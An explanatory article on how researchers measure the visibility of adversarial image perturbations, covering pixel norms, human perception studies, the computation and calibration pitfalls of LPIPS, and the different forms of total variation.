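# Measuring how visible adversarial image perturbations are with LPIPS and total variation

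## What does it mean for a change to an image to be imperceptible?

An adversarial perturbation is a change made to an image so that a computer-vision model gives a wrong output, or one chosen by an attacker. The change is usually small, and the people who publish such attacks usually claim that a viewer will not notice it. Perceptual stealth is how hard the perturbation is for a person to notice under stated viewing conditions. Two measures often serve as evidence of stealth. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) is a distance between two images computed from features inside a pretrained neural network, and total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. The word "imperceptible" covers several different claims, and whether either measure supports a claim of stealth depends on which one is meant.

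The best-known example is a photograph of a panda, which the image classifier GoogLeNet recognised correctly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) worked out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would push the classifier towards error, then moved each value in that direction by the same tiny amount. GoogLeNet labelled the altered picture a gibbon, though a person sees the same panda in both versions.

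### Code values, budgets and norms

An ordinary 8-bit colour image stores three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue. These numbers, called code values, are not proportional to the light that the screen emits, which matters for dark pixels. A perturbation budget is the largest change that an attack may make to any code value, written as a fraction of the range, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value move up or down by at most 8. The clean image is the image before the attack. According to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used attack toolkit, larger budgets fool the model more often but make the changes easier for a person to detect.

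To express the size of a whole perturbation as one number, researchers use a norm. For a clean image *x* and a perturbed image *x′*, the general formula is

$$\|x'-x\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |x'_i - x_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

where *i* runs over all the code values. Three versions dominate. L0 is the number of values that changed at all. L2 is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance: square every change, add the squares, take the root. L-infinity is the single largest change, so a perturbation budget is a cap on L-infinity. Take four neighbouring pixels in a grey image, each with the value 100, and change them in two ways:

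| New values | Changes | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 104, 96, 104, 96 | +4, −4, +4, −4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 108, 100, 100, 100 | +8, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 8 | 8 |

The two changes have the same L2 norm but differ in the other two norms. The difference is larger in a full-size image. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels holds 268,203 code values. Changing every value by 8 adds a faint grain over the whole picture and gives an L2 norm of about 4,143. Turning 88 adjacent black pixels white gives about the same L2 norm but makes a white spot nine or ten pixels across.

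Goodfellow and his co-authors based their choice of L-infinity on the precision of files and sensors, not on human vision. An 8-bit image discards any difference finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to smaller changes. This argument does not apply when the budget exceeds that precision. A budget of 8/255 lets each pixel value change by up to eight steps, all of which the file can record. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called the choice of L-infinity "reasonable but arbitrary" and pointed out that human observers also respond to how many pixels change.

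Researchers also adopted pixel norms out of convenience and habit. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms in their attacks. A fifth of those 27 assumed without evidence that norms match human perception, and half used norms because other papers did. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), a study of medical scans, still lists L2 and L-infinity as the common choices, though it treats imperceptibility to human observers as a further requirement.

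### Equal norms, unequal visibility

If we add the same random noise of up to 8 code values to a photograph of plain blue sky and a photograph of gravel, the two perturbations are equal in every norm. The noise may show as grain on the sky, where nothing else varies, but it is much harder to see on the gravel, where the existing differences are many times larger. A busy texture makes a change less visible, an effect called contrast masking.

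In *Towards Imperceptible Query-limited Adversarial Attacks with Perceptual Feature Fidelity Loss*, Quan, Guo and Srivastava (2021) added the same total amount of noise to two copies of a photograph, with a root-mean-square change of about 27 code values. At least to their own eyes, the noise produced obvious grain when it was spread evenly, but not when it was concentrated where the picture already had detail. Colour also affects how visible noise is. In *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019) added noise of up to 15 code values to a plain green square, once in the green channel and once in the blue, and only the green version looks noisy.

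Those illustrations were not tested on observers, but Sen and his colleagues did run an experiment. Each participant saw a clean photograph and pressed an arrow key to strengthen a change until the picture first looked different. In one test on a photograph of a cat, the change affected the red value of 288 pixels. The median participant noticed it at 62 code values when those pixels were scattered at random, but at 37 when they lay around the cat's eyes. No norm can account for that gap, since the two perturbations have identical norms at any given strength. In a test on the panda, shifting every value in a central square became noticeable at 6 code values, whereas shifting every value in the whole picture took 9.5. At these thresholds, the square was the smaller perturbation by every norm. Sen and colleagues suspect that people noticed its edges against the black-and-white animal. They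 had 42 usable participants and three photographs, which is a small sample for estimating anyone's threshold but enough to refute the idea that some norm tracks visibility in general.

A small L0 norm does not even guarantee that people will still read a digit correctly. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) asked 201 people to read handwritten digits. They read 95% of clean digits correctly, and 97% of digits in which an ordinary attack had altered about 4.9% of the pixels. When a member of the team retouched the digits by hand, altering about 4.5% of the pixels, accuracy fell to 3%. Images can also look similar when the norm of the change is large. A slight rotation or shift of a small photograph can change at least 3,010 of its 3,072 values and leave it looking much the same. Reading a digit correctly is a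 far looser standard than failing to notice a change, since people can read a 7 through visible speckle.

### Four questions behind one word

A claim that a perturbation is imperceptible could answer any of these:

1. Can a person tell the perturbed image from the clean one when both are side by side?
2. Can a person who is looking for changes find one without seeing the clean image?
3. Does the image strike a person as suspicious?
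4. Can software detect the change?

A change can easily be imperceptible by one test and not by another. A slight colour shift over a whole photograph may be obvious next to the original but impossible to spot alone. A viewer may see grain and attribute it to a cheap camera. Software that holds the original file can easily detect a change of one code value, whether or not people can see it.

LPIPS can at most indicate whether people would notice a change when comparing two images side by side. It is a full-reference metric, meaning that it compares a changed image with its clean original, which a person who sees a single picture online doesn't have. If people can't tell two images apart in direct comparison, they also won't notice the change from one image alone, though the reverse doesn't hold. But an LPIPS value only estimates how that comparison would turn out, and software may detect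 changes that people can't see.

In other studies, participants judge images without seeing the clean originals. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which presents an attack on models that take both images and text, showed people 50 single images, half of them perturbed, and asked them to label each one "perturbed" or "clean". They caught 42% of the perturbed images at a budget of 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. These rates mean little without knowing how often the same people labelled clean images "perturbed". The paper also compared four attacks by showing participants 40 images and asking them to pick the 20 most perturbed. They picked images made with the new attack about 30% of the time, compared with 84% for the worst attack. All 40 images were perturbed and participants had to pick half, so the average had to be 50% regardless of how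 visible the perturbations were. The 30% therefore shows how the new attack ranks against the other three, and is not a detection rate.

Suspicion is harder to study, because asking people whether an image looks altered makes them suspicious. Sharif and his co-authors give the example of airport staff who might or might not notice a disguised traveller. What matters there is whether the traveller stands out, not whether he resembles an earlier photograph of himself. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) come closest to measuring suspicion. They had 346 people rate single images on a five-point scale from "definitely modified" (−2) to "definitely real" (+2). The attacks they tested are not limited by a pixel norm and instead recolour the image or rework it with an image generator. To pass, an attack's images had to score within 0.2 points of real photographs on average, and all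 six attacks failed. People mildly doubted the real photographs too, which averaged 0.92 in one of the experiments, so a stealthy image has to raise no more doubt than genuine pictures already do. However, the participants knew they were looking for alterations, whereas a moderator working through a queue may not be looking for them.

Detection by software is studied in a separate literature. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) lists detection-based defences as their own class of protection. People and software can disagree about the same images. Fazlija and colleagues found that human raters distinguished the output of all six of their attacks from real photographs, while GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, consistently flagged the output of only four.

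### Measuring what observers can see

The arrow-key experiment with the cat and the panda estimated a just noticeable difference (JND), the smallest change that an observer detects at a stated rate. Letting people stop when they feel they notice something is quick, but the result then depends on temperament as well as eyesight, because a cautious participant presses the key a few more times to be sure.

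A two-alternative forced choice (2AFC) test removes most of that problem. The observer sees two images, one clean and one perturbed, and must say which is perturbed, even when unsure. Someone who sees no difference will be right about half the time. The experimenter repeats this at several perturbation strengths, plots the share of correct answers, and takes the strength at which that share reaches a chosen level, often 75%, as the just-noticeable difference (JND).

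*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports a test close to this design, in which volunteers had to identify the perturbed image in pairs of face photographs, with 30 pairs at each budget. They performed at chance at 4/255 and were right 60.8% of the time at 8/255. If they guessed at random whenever they didn't see the change, they saw it in roughly 22% of cases at 8/255. That budget can't be classed simply as perceptible or imperceptible, because the same perturbation was visible on some trials and not on others.

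The answers that participants can choose from also affect the score. *IAP* (2025), which presents an attack confined to a patch of the image, showed pairs of images to 28 people with a machine-learning background and let them answer "both look clean". They correctly picked out its patches 4.2% of the time, against 94.5% for a rival attack. This difference is probably real, but the 4.2% cannot be compared with the 60.8% from the face photographs. Participants who saw nothing could say so in the *IAP* study, whereas in the face study they would have scored about 50% by guessing.

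How often people notice a change also depends on the observer and the viewing conditions. In the first *SCOOTER* experiment, 17 of 128 invited people failed a colour-vision test, even though the recruitment service had already screened out those who reported colour blindness. Sen's participants could go back to the clean image as often as they liked, and none used a phone, because the screen would have been too small. Doubling the distance from a display halves the visual angle of each pixel, which makes fine grain harder to see. People are also less likely to notice a change at a glance than in a minute's inspection. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks, recommends that limits on perturbations vary with image content and viewing conditions. The claim that a perturbation at 8/255 is invisible is incomplete without the observer, screen, viewing distance and viewing time.

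### From norms to perceptual scores

Tests with people are slow. A *SCOOTER* session takes about 18 minutes of paid time and yields ratings of 100 images, while an attack algorithm may need a measure of visibility at each of thousands of steps. Norms can be computed instantly, but they don't account for texture, colour or position. Researchers therefore looked for formulas that could be computed automatically, like norms, but would match human perception more closely.

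Zhao and his co-authors replaced the L2 norm with CIEDE2000, a colour-difference formula fitted to large human studies. In one comparison with a standard attack, the average largest change rose from 8.45 to 15.57 code values, while the total colour difference fell from 114 to 68. Their attack was built to minimise colour difference, so the fall shows that the optimisation worked but is not independent evidence that people notice the changes less.

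LPIPS is a more general distance, intended to respond to texture and structure as well as colour. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) compared it with human judgements of images from several kinds of attack, and found that LPIPS computed from the AlexNet network correlated well with how often people noticed a perturbation. But in earlier work, Sen and his colleagues had also tested a plain distance between features from the last hidden layer of the Inception V3 classifier, on images that participants had marked as just noticeably different. For a photograph of a macaw, the median distance was 1.8 with scattered red dots and 13.6 with an adversarial perturbation, although people had judged both changes barely visible. LPIPS may be less prone to this problem because it uses features from several layers and weights them to fit human judgements. It might still overstate how visible adversarial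 perturbations are, because they are designed to change a network's features a lot while altering the picture very little.

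## What does LPIPS compute?

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, built LPIPS on three existing image classifiers: AlexNet, VGG and SqueezeNet. Each LPIPS score uses one of these networks, called its backbone. All three had been trained to name the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, not to predict what people notice.

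These networks slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, with high values wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern. A layer therefore has one number per channel at each position in the grid, and these numbers form that position's feature vector. Filters in early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and those in later layers to larger, more complex patterns. LPIPS uses five layers of VGG, with 64, 128, 256, 512 and 512 channels. The grids shrink from layer to layer, so a 64 by 64 pixel image has 4,096 positions in the first of these layers and 16 in the last.

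### From two images to one number

The calculation has six steps:

1. Run both images through the backbone and record the feature vectors at each chosen layer.
2. Divide every feature vector by its own length, so that all of them have length 1.
3. At each position, subtract one image's vector from the other's.
4. Multiply each channel's difference by a weight for that channel, square the results and add them up.
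5. Average these sums over all positions in the layer.
6. Add the averages from all the layers.

As a formula, the LPIPS distance between a clean image *x* and a perturbed image *x′* is

$$d(x,x') = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \big\| w_l \odot (\hat{y}^{\,l}_{hw} - \hat{y}'^{\,l}_{hw}) \big\|_2^2$$

where *l* runs over the layers, *H* and *W* are the height and width of a layer's grid, and *h* and *w* pick out one position in it. The two *ŷ* terms are the feature vectors after step 2, *w* with the subscript *l* is the layer's list of channel weights, and ⊙ means multiplying channel by channel. According to *E-LPIPS* (2019), which proposes a modified version of the metric, earlier distances based on VGG features differed from this one only in minor details.

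Suppose a network has one layer with four positions and two channels, both weighted 1, and the perturbation changes the feature vector at only one position, from (3, 4) to (4, 3). Both vectors have length 5, so step 2 scales them to (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The differences are −0.2 and 0.2, and their squares add up to 0.08. The other three positions contribute nothing, so the LPIPS distance is the average over all four, 0.02. In a layer with 4,096 positions, the same change at one position would add only about 0.00002, so averaging can hide a small but obvious change.

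If the vector at the fourth position instead doubles from (3, 4) to (6, 8), both versions are (0.6, 0.8) after step 2, and the contribution is zero. A layer adds to the score only when the proportions between its channels change, no matter how much their overall strength changes. Doubling the features at one layer can still change the proportions at a later one, so the full score may not be zero. A position with very weak features that goes from (0.03, 0.04) to (0.04, 0.03) contributes the same 0.08 as the strong one did. With all weights at 1, only the angle between the two vectors matters, which is why Zhang and his co-authors describe the unweighted version as a cosine distance.

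Because step 4 squares the differences, an attack with a quarter of another's LPIPS score may have changed the features about half as much. For example, if the fourth vector moves only halfway, from (3, 4) to (3.5, 3.5), it contributes about 0.02, a quarter of what the full move did.

The released software applies the weights differently from the printed formula. In torch-fidelity's *Source code for torch_fidelity.sample_similarity_lpips*, which adapts the official code, the code squares the differences before multiplying them by the weights. A weight of 0.5 therefore halves a channel's contribution, whereas the printed formula would cut it to a quarter. The two versions can express the same distances because none of the weights is negative, but putting the released weights into the printed formula gives the wrong score.

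### Where the weights come from

Zhang and colleagues chose the weights to fit human judgements. They collected the judgements in the BAPPS dataset (Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity), which holds about 484,000 of them, all of one kind. Each participant saw a 64 by 64 pixel patch of a photograph and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. This is a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC) test in which both options are distorted, and people can answer easily even when both distortions are obvious.

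The distortions fall into three groups:

- **Traditional distortions** are ordinary image operations: shifts in brightness, colour, contrast or saturation, several kinds of noise, blur, small shifts and warps, and JPEG compression. There are 20 of these, plus 308 combinations of two in sequence.
- **Network-made distortions** are the flawed outputs of 96 small neural networks, which the team trained briefly on tasks such as removing noise or adding colour.
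- **Real algorithm outputs** come from published methods for enlarging images, generating in-between video frames, removing blur from video and colouring black-and-white photographs.

None of the distortions in the dataset is an adversarial perturbation. Random noise is perhaps the closest, but it doesn't tend to push a classifier towards an error.

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and took about three seconds per choice. The team could not control their screens or viewing distance. It mixed in pairs with an obvious answer to catch careless workers, and about 90% of workers got at least 14 of 15 right. Using small patches helped the team cover many distortions and kept people's attention on detail, since they seldom show a whole scene. It also meant participants never had to find a small change in a large photograph.

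To fit the channel weights, the team froze the backbone and computed the distance from the original to each distorted version. A small additional network took the two distances and predicted which version people would choose. Training adjusted this network and the channel weights together to match people's answers as closely as possible. The team kept the channel weights at zero or above so that a larger difference in a feature could never make two images count as more similar.

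For AlexNet this left 1,152 weights, about half of which ended up at exactly zero. The weights are zero for 79.7% of the channels in the first layer but only 27.7% in the fifth, so LPIPS with AlexNet directly uses only about 20% of the first-layer channels.

Training only required LPIPS to order the two distortions in each pair correctly. The additional network could adapt to distances on any scale, so training did not tie any particular LPIPS value to the point where people start to notice a change. A cut-off such as "below 0.05 is invisible" has to come from a separate experiment.

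### The same-or-different test

BAPPS also includes a smaller test that is more relevant to stealth. People saw an original patch for one second, a blank gap for a quarter of a second, and a second patch for one second, then said whether the two patches were the same. The team collected three answers for each of 9,600 distorted pairs and used none of them to fit the weights.

Participants answered "same" for only 27.9% of the distorted pairs, so most of the distortions in this test were visible even at a glance. People sometimes report a difference where there is none, and the control pairs help estimate how often. Of every 40 control pairs, 32 were identical and 8 had heavy noise, and participants called 70.4% of all control pairs "same". If they always spotted the noise, they called about 12% of the identical pairs different. Allowing for such false alarms, they probably noticed the change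 in about two-thirds of the distorted pairs. Claims of stealth are about changes people miss, like those in the remaining third, and BAPPS has much less evidence about these.

Zhang and colleagues scored metrics on this test by sorting the pairs from the smallest distance to the largest. A good metric puts the pairs that people called "same" first. The score is the average precision, which is 100% if every such pair comes before all the others and roughly 28% for a random order. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (Severo, Theis and Ballé, 2023) lists 51.9% for LPIPS on traditional distortions and 67.9% on network-made ones, compared with 33.7% and 58.2% for the L2 norm. LPIPS orders barely visible and clearly visible changes much better than L2 does, but with many mistakes. The metric proposed in that paper uses no neural network or training data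 and scored 55.9% on the traditional distortions, above LPIPS.

Zhang and colleagues also found that metrics that did well on the forced-choice test tended to do well on the other test, with a correlation of 0.928. This makes the forced-choice results more credible as a measure of perception. But a correlation between metrics' overall scores doesn't establish that any of them is accurate for changes that people can only just see.

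### Agreement with human choices

Most descriptions of LPIPS as matching human perception are based on the forced-choice results. A metric's score is the share of human judges who chose the distorted patch with the smaller distance from the original under that metric. Random guessing would score 50%. The table gives the scores Zhang and colleagues reported. "Calibrated" versions use the fitted channel weights, while "uncalibrated" versions weight all channels equally. SSIM (structural similarity index) is an older formula that compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows of the two images.

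| Method | Traditional and network-made distortions | Real algorithms | All six test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 82.6% | 69.5% | 73.9% |
| L2 | 68.9% | 60.3% | 63.2% |
| SSIM | 69.7% | 59.8% | 63.1% |
| AlexNet with random filters | 70.6% | 61.1% | 64.3% |
| AlexNet, uncalibrated | 76.8% | 65.0% | 68.9% |
| AlexNet, calibrated | 78.7% | 65.3% | 69.8% |
| VGG, uncalibrated | 75.7% | 62.6% | 67.0% |
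| VGG, calibrated | 79.4% | 64.1% | 69.2% |
| SqueezeNet, uncalibrated | 78.0% | 64.0% | 68.6% |
| SqueezeNet, calibrated | 79.8% | 65.1% | 70.0% |

Uncalibrated AlexNet features agree with people 68.9% of the time, about halfway between L2 and the human figure. This is a real improvement on pixel norms, but a smaller one than the name "perceptual" might suggest, because L2 already agrees with people 63.2% of the time.

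The human figure of 73.9% is not perfection, and a metric could in principle beat it. Five people judged each set of patches in the test data. If a share *p* of them chose the first version, the team took the expected score of one more person to be

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

which is the chance that two judges drawn at random agree. For a split of 4 to 1, this gives 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. A metric that always sided with the majority would score 0.80 on the same example. Severo and colleagues worked out the best possible score for each of the six test sets, from 74.0% for video deblurring to 88.5% for network-made distortions, and these average about 80%.

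The human figure is also a little too high, because the formula can pair a judge with himself. When five people split 4 to 1, only 6 of the 10 pairs agree, which is 60%, but the formula gives 68%. Correcting this lowers the overall average from 73.9% to about 67%. By that standard, LPIPS predicts one person's choice about as well as another person's choice does. People often disagree about which of two distortions is worse, and five votes are too few to separate real disagreement from chance. *Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment* (2026) gives the small number of votes as one reason why metrics generally do worse on BAPPS than on a dataset with up to 40 votes per comparison. Its model reached 68.8% on BAPPS, higher than every metric it was compared with.

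*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), a study of how closely vision models match human judgements, still uses BAPPS as its test of low-level similarity. Severo and colleagues doubt that BAPPS results carry over from small patches to larger images. Their own metric averages about 68% on the six test sets, close to uncalibrated AlexNet, so a good BAPPS score doesn't require features from a trained classifier.

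### How much does calibration add?

The "learned" in LPIPS refers to its fitted weights, which account for little of its performance. On the real algorithms, which were not used in the fitting, the fitted weights raised agreement with human judgements by 1.1 percentage points for SqueezeNet, 0.3 for AlexNet and 1.5 for VGG. The gains were larger on traditional and network-made distortions, up to 3.7 points for VGG, but the weights had been fitted to other examples of those distortions. Retraining the entire backbone on the human judgements raised agreement on those distortions further, yet for AlexNet it lowered agreement on the real algorithms from 65.0% to 64.3%.

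A later comparison found even less benefit from calibration. In *Structured Uncertainty Similarity Score (SUSS)*, Seidler, Campbell and Simpson (2025) ran LPIPS on the same six test sets. Calibration raised the score from 68.6% to 68.7% for AlexNet and lowered it from 66.8% to 66.7% for VGG.

The fitted weights are unlikely to fix the problem that Sen and his colleagues found with plain feature distances on adversarial perturbations. Calibration hardly improves agreement with human judgments on kinds of distortion absent from the training data, and that data included no adversarial perturbations. Attacks can also target LPIPS itself.

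### Settings that change the score

Two papers can report different LPIPS scores for the same pair of images because the name covers a family of calculations. The most obvious difference between them is the backbone. AlexNet and VGG have different filters, different numbers of channels and separately fitted weights, so their distances are on different scales. Zhang, Isola and colleagues explain in *Perceptual Similarity Metric and Dataset*, the documentation for their software, that AlexNet is the default and performs best as a measurement, while VGG is closer to the distances traditionally used to train image generators. *Similarity and Quality Metrics for MR Image-To-Image Translation* (2024), a study of metrics for medical scans, repeats this advice and uses AlexNet. Readers can't interpret the score in an attack paper that doesn't name its backbone, and researchers who choose the backbone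 after seeing the results can pick the one with the lowest score.

Even scores from a single backbone are hard to interpret on their own. The page *Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS)*, by Lightning AI, documents the version in TorchMetrics, a widely used software library. In one example, the SqueezeNet version gives a distance of about 0.10 between unrelated images of random noise. Such images look alike in texture, but their pixels are unrelated, so a distance of 0.10 doesn't guarantee that two images are nearly identical. By default, the library also averages over all the pairs it receives, so a batch may get a low score even if some of its perturbations are conspicuous.

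The fitted weights come in two versions, 0.0 and 0.1. In their documentation, Zhang and colleagues ask authors to state which one they used. Version 0.1 is now the default, and version 0.0 contained a normalisation bug, according to the IQA-PyTorch documentation page *pyiqa.archs.lpips_arch*. The release number of the LPIPS package, such as 0.1.4, does not identify the weights, because the package can load either version. A separate setting turns calibration off, and a paper may still report the result as LPIPS.

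Input scaling causes errors that are harder to spot. The official software expects each colour value to lie between −1 (black) and 1 (full brightness), but many image programs store values between 0 and 1. TorchMetrics expects −1 to 1 unless the user changes a setting, IQA-PyTorch converts from the 0-to-1 range by default, and torch-fidelity takes code values from 0 to 255 and rescales them internally. Someone who passes 0-to-1 values to software that expects −1 to 1 gets a score and no warning. The backbone then receives a washed-out picture with black turned to mid-grey. The perturbation is also halved, so a change of 8 code values reaches the backbone as 0.031 instead of 0.063.

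This mistake has affected published results in another field. *FreeTimeGS++* (2026), a paper on reconstructing moving 3D scenes from video, reports that a widely used evaluation program has this mismatch and that it systematically lowers LPIPS scores. *NerfBaselines* (2024), which re-ran published methods for generating new views of a scene, traced unusually large discrepancies in VGG-based LPIPS to wrongly scaled inputs. The same error in an attack paper would probably make the perturbation seem less visible than it is.

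Resolution affects LPIPS because the filters cover a fixed number of pixels. If an image is enlarged, each filter covers a smaller part of the scene, and the features change. Shrinking can remove a perturbation altogether. If an attack changes four neighbouring pixels from 100 to 104, 96, 104 and 96, averaging them in pairs to halve the width gives 100 and 100, the same as in the clean image. LPIPS would then be zero for a pattern that may be visible at full size. The torch-fidelity code offers this kind of resizing as an option. Authors may have to enlarge very small images because each backbone has a minimum input size.

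LPIPS has no setting for screen size or viewing distance. When Zhang and colleagues tested their features on TID2013, an older collection of human quality ratings, they resized the images to five resolutions, with the shorter side between 128 and 512 pixels, and averaged across them. Most attack papers report LPIPS at a single resolution, which may not be the one people would view the image at.

An LPIPS score depends on the clean images, backbone, weights, input scaling and resolution, so a score of 0.03 in one paper and 0.06 in another does not show that the first attack is harder to see. The comparison becomes meaningful if someone recomputes both scores with all five kept the same.

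## What does total variation compute, and what does it miss?

Total variation (TV) is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, so a flat image has a TV of zero and a noisy image has a high one. Unlike LPIPS, it doesn't need a trained network or weights fitted to human choices. TV measures how rough an image is, not how visible a change to it would be.

### Two formulas

Take a grey image *x*, and let *x* with the subscripts *i* and *j* be the pixel in row *i* and column *j*. The anisotropic form of TV adds the vertical and horizontal differences at every pixel:

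$$\mathrm{TV}_{\text{aniso}}(x) = \sum_{i,j} \big( |x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j}| + |x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j}| \big)$$

The isotropic form first combines the two differences as if they were the short sides of a right-angled triangle:

$$\mathrm{TV}_{\text{iso}}(x) = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{(x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j})^2}$$

If a pixel differs by 3 from the pixel below it and by 4 from the pixel to its right, it adds 7 to the anisotropic total and 5 to the isotropic total. The anisotropic total is always between 1 and about 1.41 times the isotropic total. Pixels in the last row or column lack a neighbour below or to the right, so implementations usually count the missing difference as zero.

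The names "isotropic" and "anisotropic" refer to direction. Getreuer (2012) notes in *Rudin–Osher–Fatemi Total Variation Denoising using Split Bregman* that rotating an image leaves isotropic TV unchanged but can change anisotropic TV. For example, if black is 0 and white is 1, a black square 100 pixels wide on a white background has an anisotropic TV of 400, the length of its outline in pixels. Rotating the square by 45 degrees turns its sides into staircases, which raises its anisotropic TV to about 566. In theory its isotropic TV stays at 400, though the pixel formula above only approximates this.

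### From removing noise to printing patterns

Rudin, Osher and Fatemi introduced TV to image processing in 1992 as a way to remove noise. Starting from a noisy image *f*, their method looks for the image *u* that makes a sum of two terms as small as possible:

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(u) + \int (u - f)^2$$

The first term is small when *u* is smooth, and the second is small when *u* stays close to the noisy image. The weight λ balances them. Noise makes pixel values jump, so a small correction to each pixel can lower TV a lot.

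Chambolle, Caselles and colleagues (2009) explain in *An introduction to Total Variation for Image Analysis* why the method does not square the differences. A penalty on squared differences removes noise but also blurs the edges of objects. If brightness has to rise from 0 to 1, a single jump adds 1 to the squared penalty, whereas ten steps of 0.1 add only 0.1 in total, so the best solution spreads the edge out. TV is 1 in both cases, so edges can stay sharp. In one of their examples, a line is 0 in its left half and 1 in its right half. With λ at 0.1, the best *u* is 0.1 on the left and 0.9 on the right, so the edge loses a fifth of its height but is still a single jump.

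According to *Total Deep Variation for Linear Inverse Problems* (2020), TV assumes that images are "piecewise constant with sparse gradients", meaning flat patches with few edges between them. It therefore suits a cartoon better than a photograph of gravel.

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, used TV for a different purpose. They wanted to reconstruct a picture from the features that a neural network had computed from it. Many different images give nearly the same features, so they added a TV penalty to steer the search towards natural-looking ones. Their version has an adjustable exponent β:

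$$\sum_{i,j} \big( (x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j})^2 \big)^{\beta/2}$$

With β at 1, this is isotropic TV. It left isolated spikes in the reconstructions because TV depends on how much the brightness changes, not how abruptly. Setting β to 2 removed the spikes but blurred the edges, as expected with squared differences.

*Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) applied TV, previously used in reconstruction, to attacks. The team used Mahendran and Vedaldi's formula to design coloured patterns for glasses frames, which they printed on paper and wore to mislead face-recognition systems. They gave two reasons for using TV. Natural images consist of smooth patches, so a smooth pattern is easier to pass off as an ordinary design. Cameras also don't reliably capture extreme differences between adjacent pixels, so a fine pattern may not survive printing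 and photographing. When the team printed and scanned a perturbation, the average error was 22.9 code values per pixel, compared with an average change of only 1.7 in their purely digital attacks on whole faces.

Sharif and colleagues counted an attack as inconspicuous if people either couldn't perceive it or took it for something natural, and the patterned glasses could meet only the second standard. *SmoothFool* (2020), a later paper on smooth perturbations, describes Sharif's TV term as a way to make the attack physically workable. Low TV helped the pattern survive being printed and photographed, which has little to do with whether people can see it.

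### A penalty is not a score

When TV is a penalty, another term always opposes it. In denoising, the result must stay close to the noisy image, which keeps it from going flat. With the glasses, the pattern must fool the face recogniser, which keeps it from becoming a single colour. The weight on TV is a practical choice. Sharif and colleagues set theirs to 0.15 because it worked, and they lacked the computing time to explore many alternatives.

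Nothing similar balances a reported TV score, and lower always counts as better. Covering an entire photograph with a plain grey rectangle would reduce the TV of the changed image to zero, even though the change would be obvious. A low score is also weak evidence that a perturbation is hard to see if the attack minimised TV.

There is no standard score for stealth. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 150 papers, lists stealthiness as one of three requirements for attacks in the physical world. But the two popular metrics it names, attack success rate and loss of accuracy, both measure the attack's effect on the model.

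### Which image does the score describe?

Unlike LPIPS, TV takes a single image as its input. An attack paper could therefore report any of three quantities under the same name:

- **The TV of the changed image** measures the roughness of the final picture, including everything that was in it before the attack.
- **The change in TV** is the TV of the changed image minus that of the clean image, and it can be negative.
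- **The TV of the perturbation** measures the roughness of the difference between the two images.

These can disagree completely. The table shows four changes to a row of four pixels, with values in code values.

| Clean row | Changed row | TV of changed row | Change in TV | TV of perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100, 100 | 104, 96, 104, 96 | 24 | +24 | 24 |
| 90, 110, 90, 110 | 94, 106, 94, 106 | 36 | −24 | 24 |
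| 90, 110, 90, 110 | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0 | −60 | 60 |
| 90, 110, 90, 110 | 98, 118, 98, 118 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The top two rows have the same perturbation (+4, −4, +4, −4). It raises TV on the flat row but lowers it on the striped row, because there it weakens the stripes. In the next row, the perturbation removes the stripes completely, so the changed row has the lowest possible TV even though the perturbation itself has the highest TV in the table. The perturbation in the last row is a uniform shift, which adds nothing to either TV value.

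The change in TV can never be larger in size than the TV of the perturbation:

$$|\mathrm{TV}(x') - \mathrm{TV}(x)| \le \mathrm{TV}(x' - x)$$

An attack may roughen one part of a picture and smooth another, so the overall change in total variation (TV) can be small. A photograph with noise in the sky and blur on the ground could have the same TV as the clean original.

The TV of the changed image is the hardest of the three to use as evidence, because it mostly reflects what the picture shows. If neighbouring pixels in a detailed photograph differ by 10 code values on average, its anisotropic TV is about 0.078 per pixel, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The same photograph with a few visible scratches might score 0.079, and an untouched photograph of fog might score 0.01. Readers need the clean image's TV to interpret the changed image's score.

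Papers don't always specify which quantity they report. *MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a paper on attacks against AI agents that operate websites from screenshots, uses TV as one of two stealth scores but doesn't specify the form of TV or the image on which it was computed.

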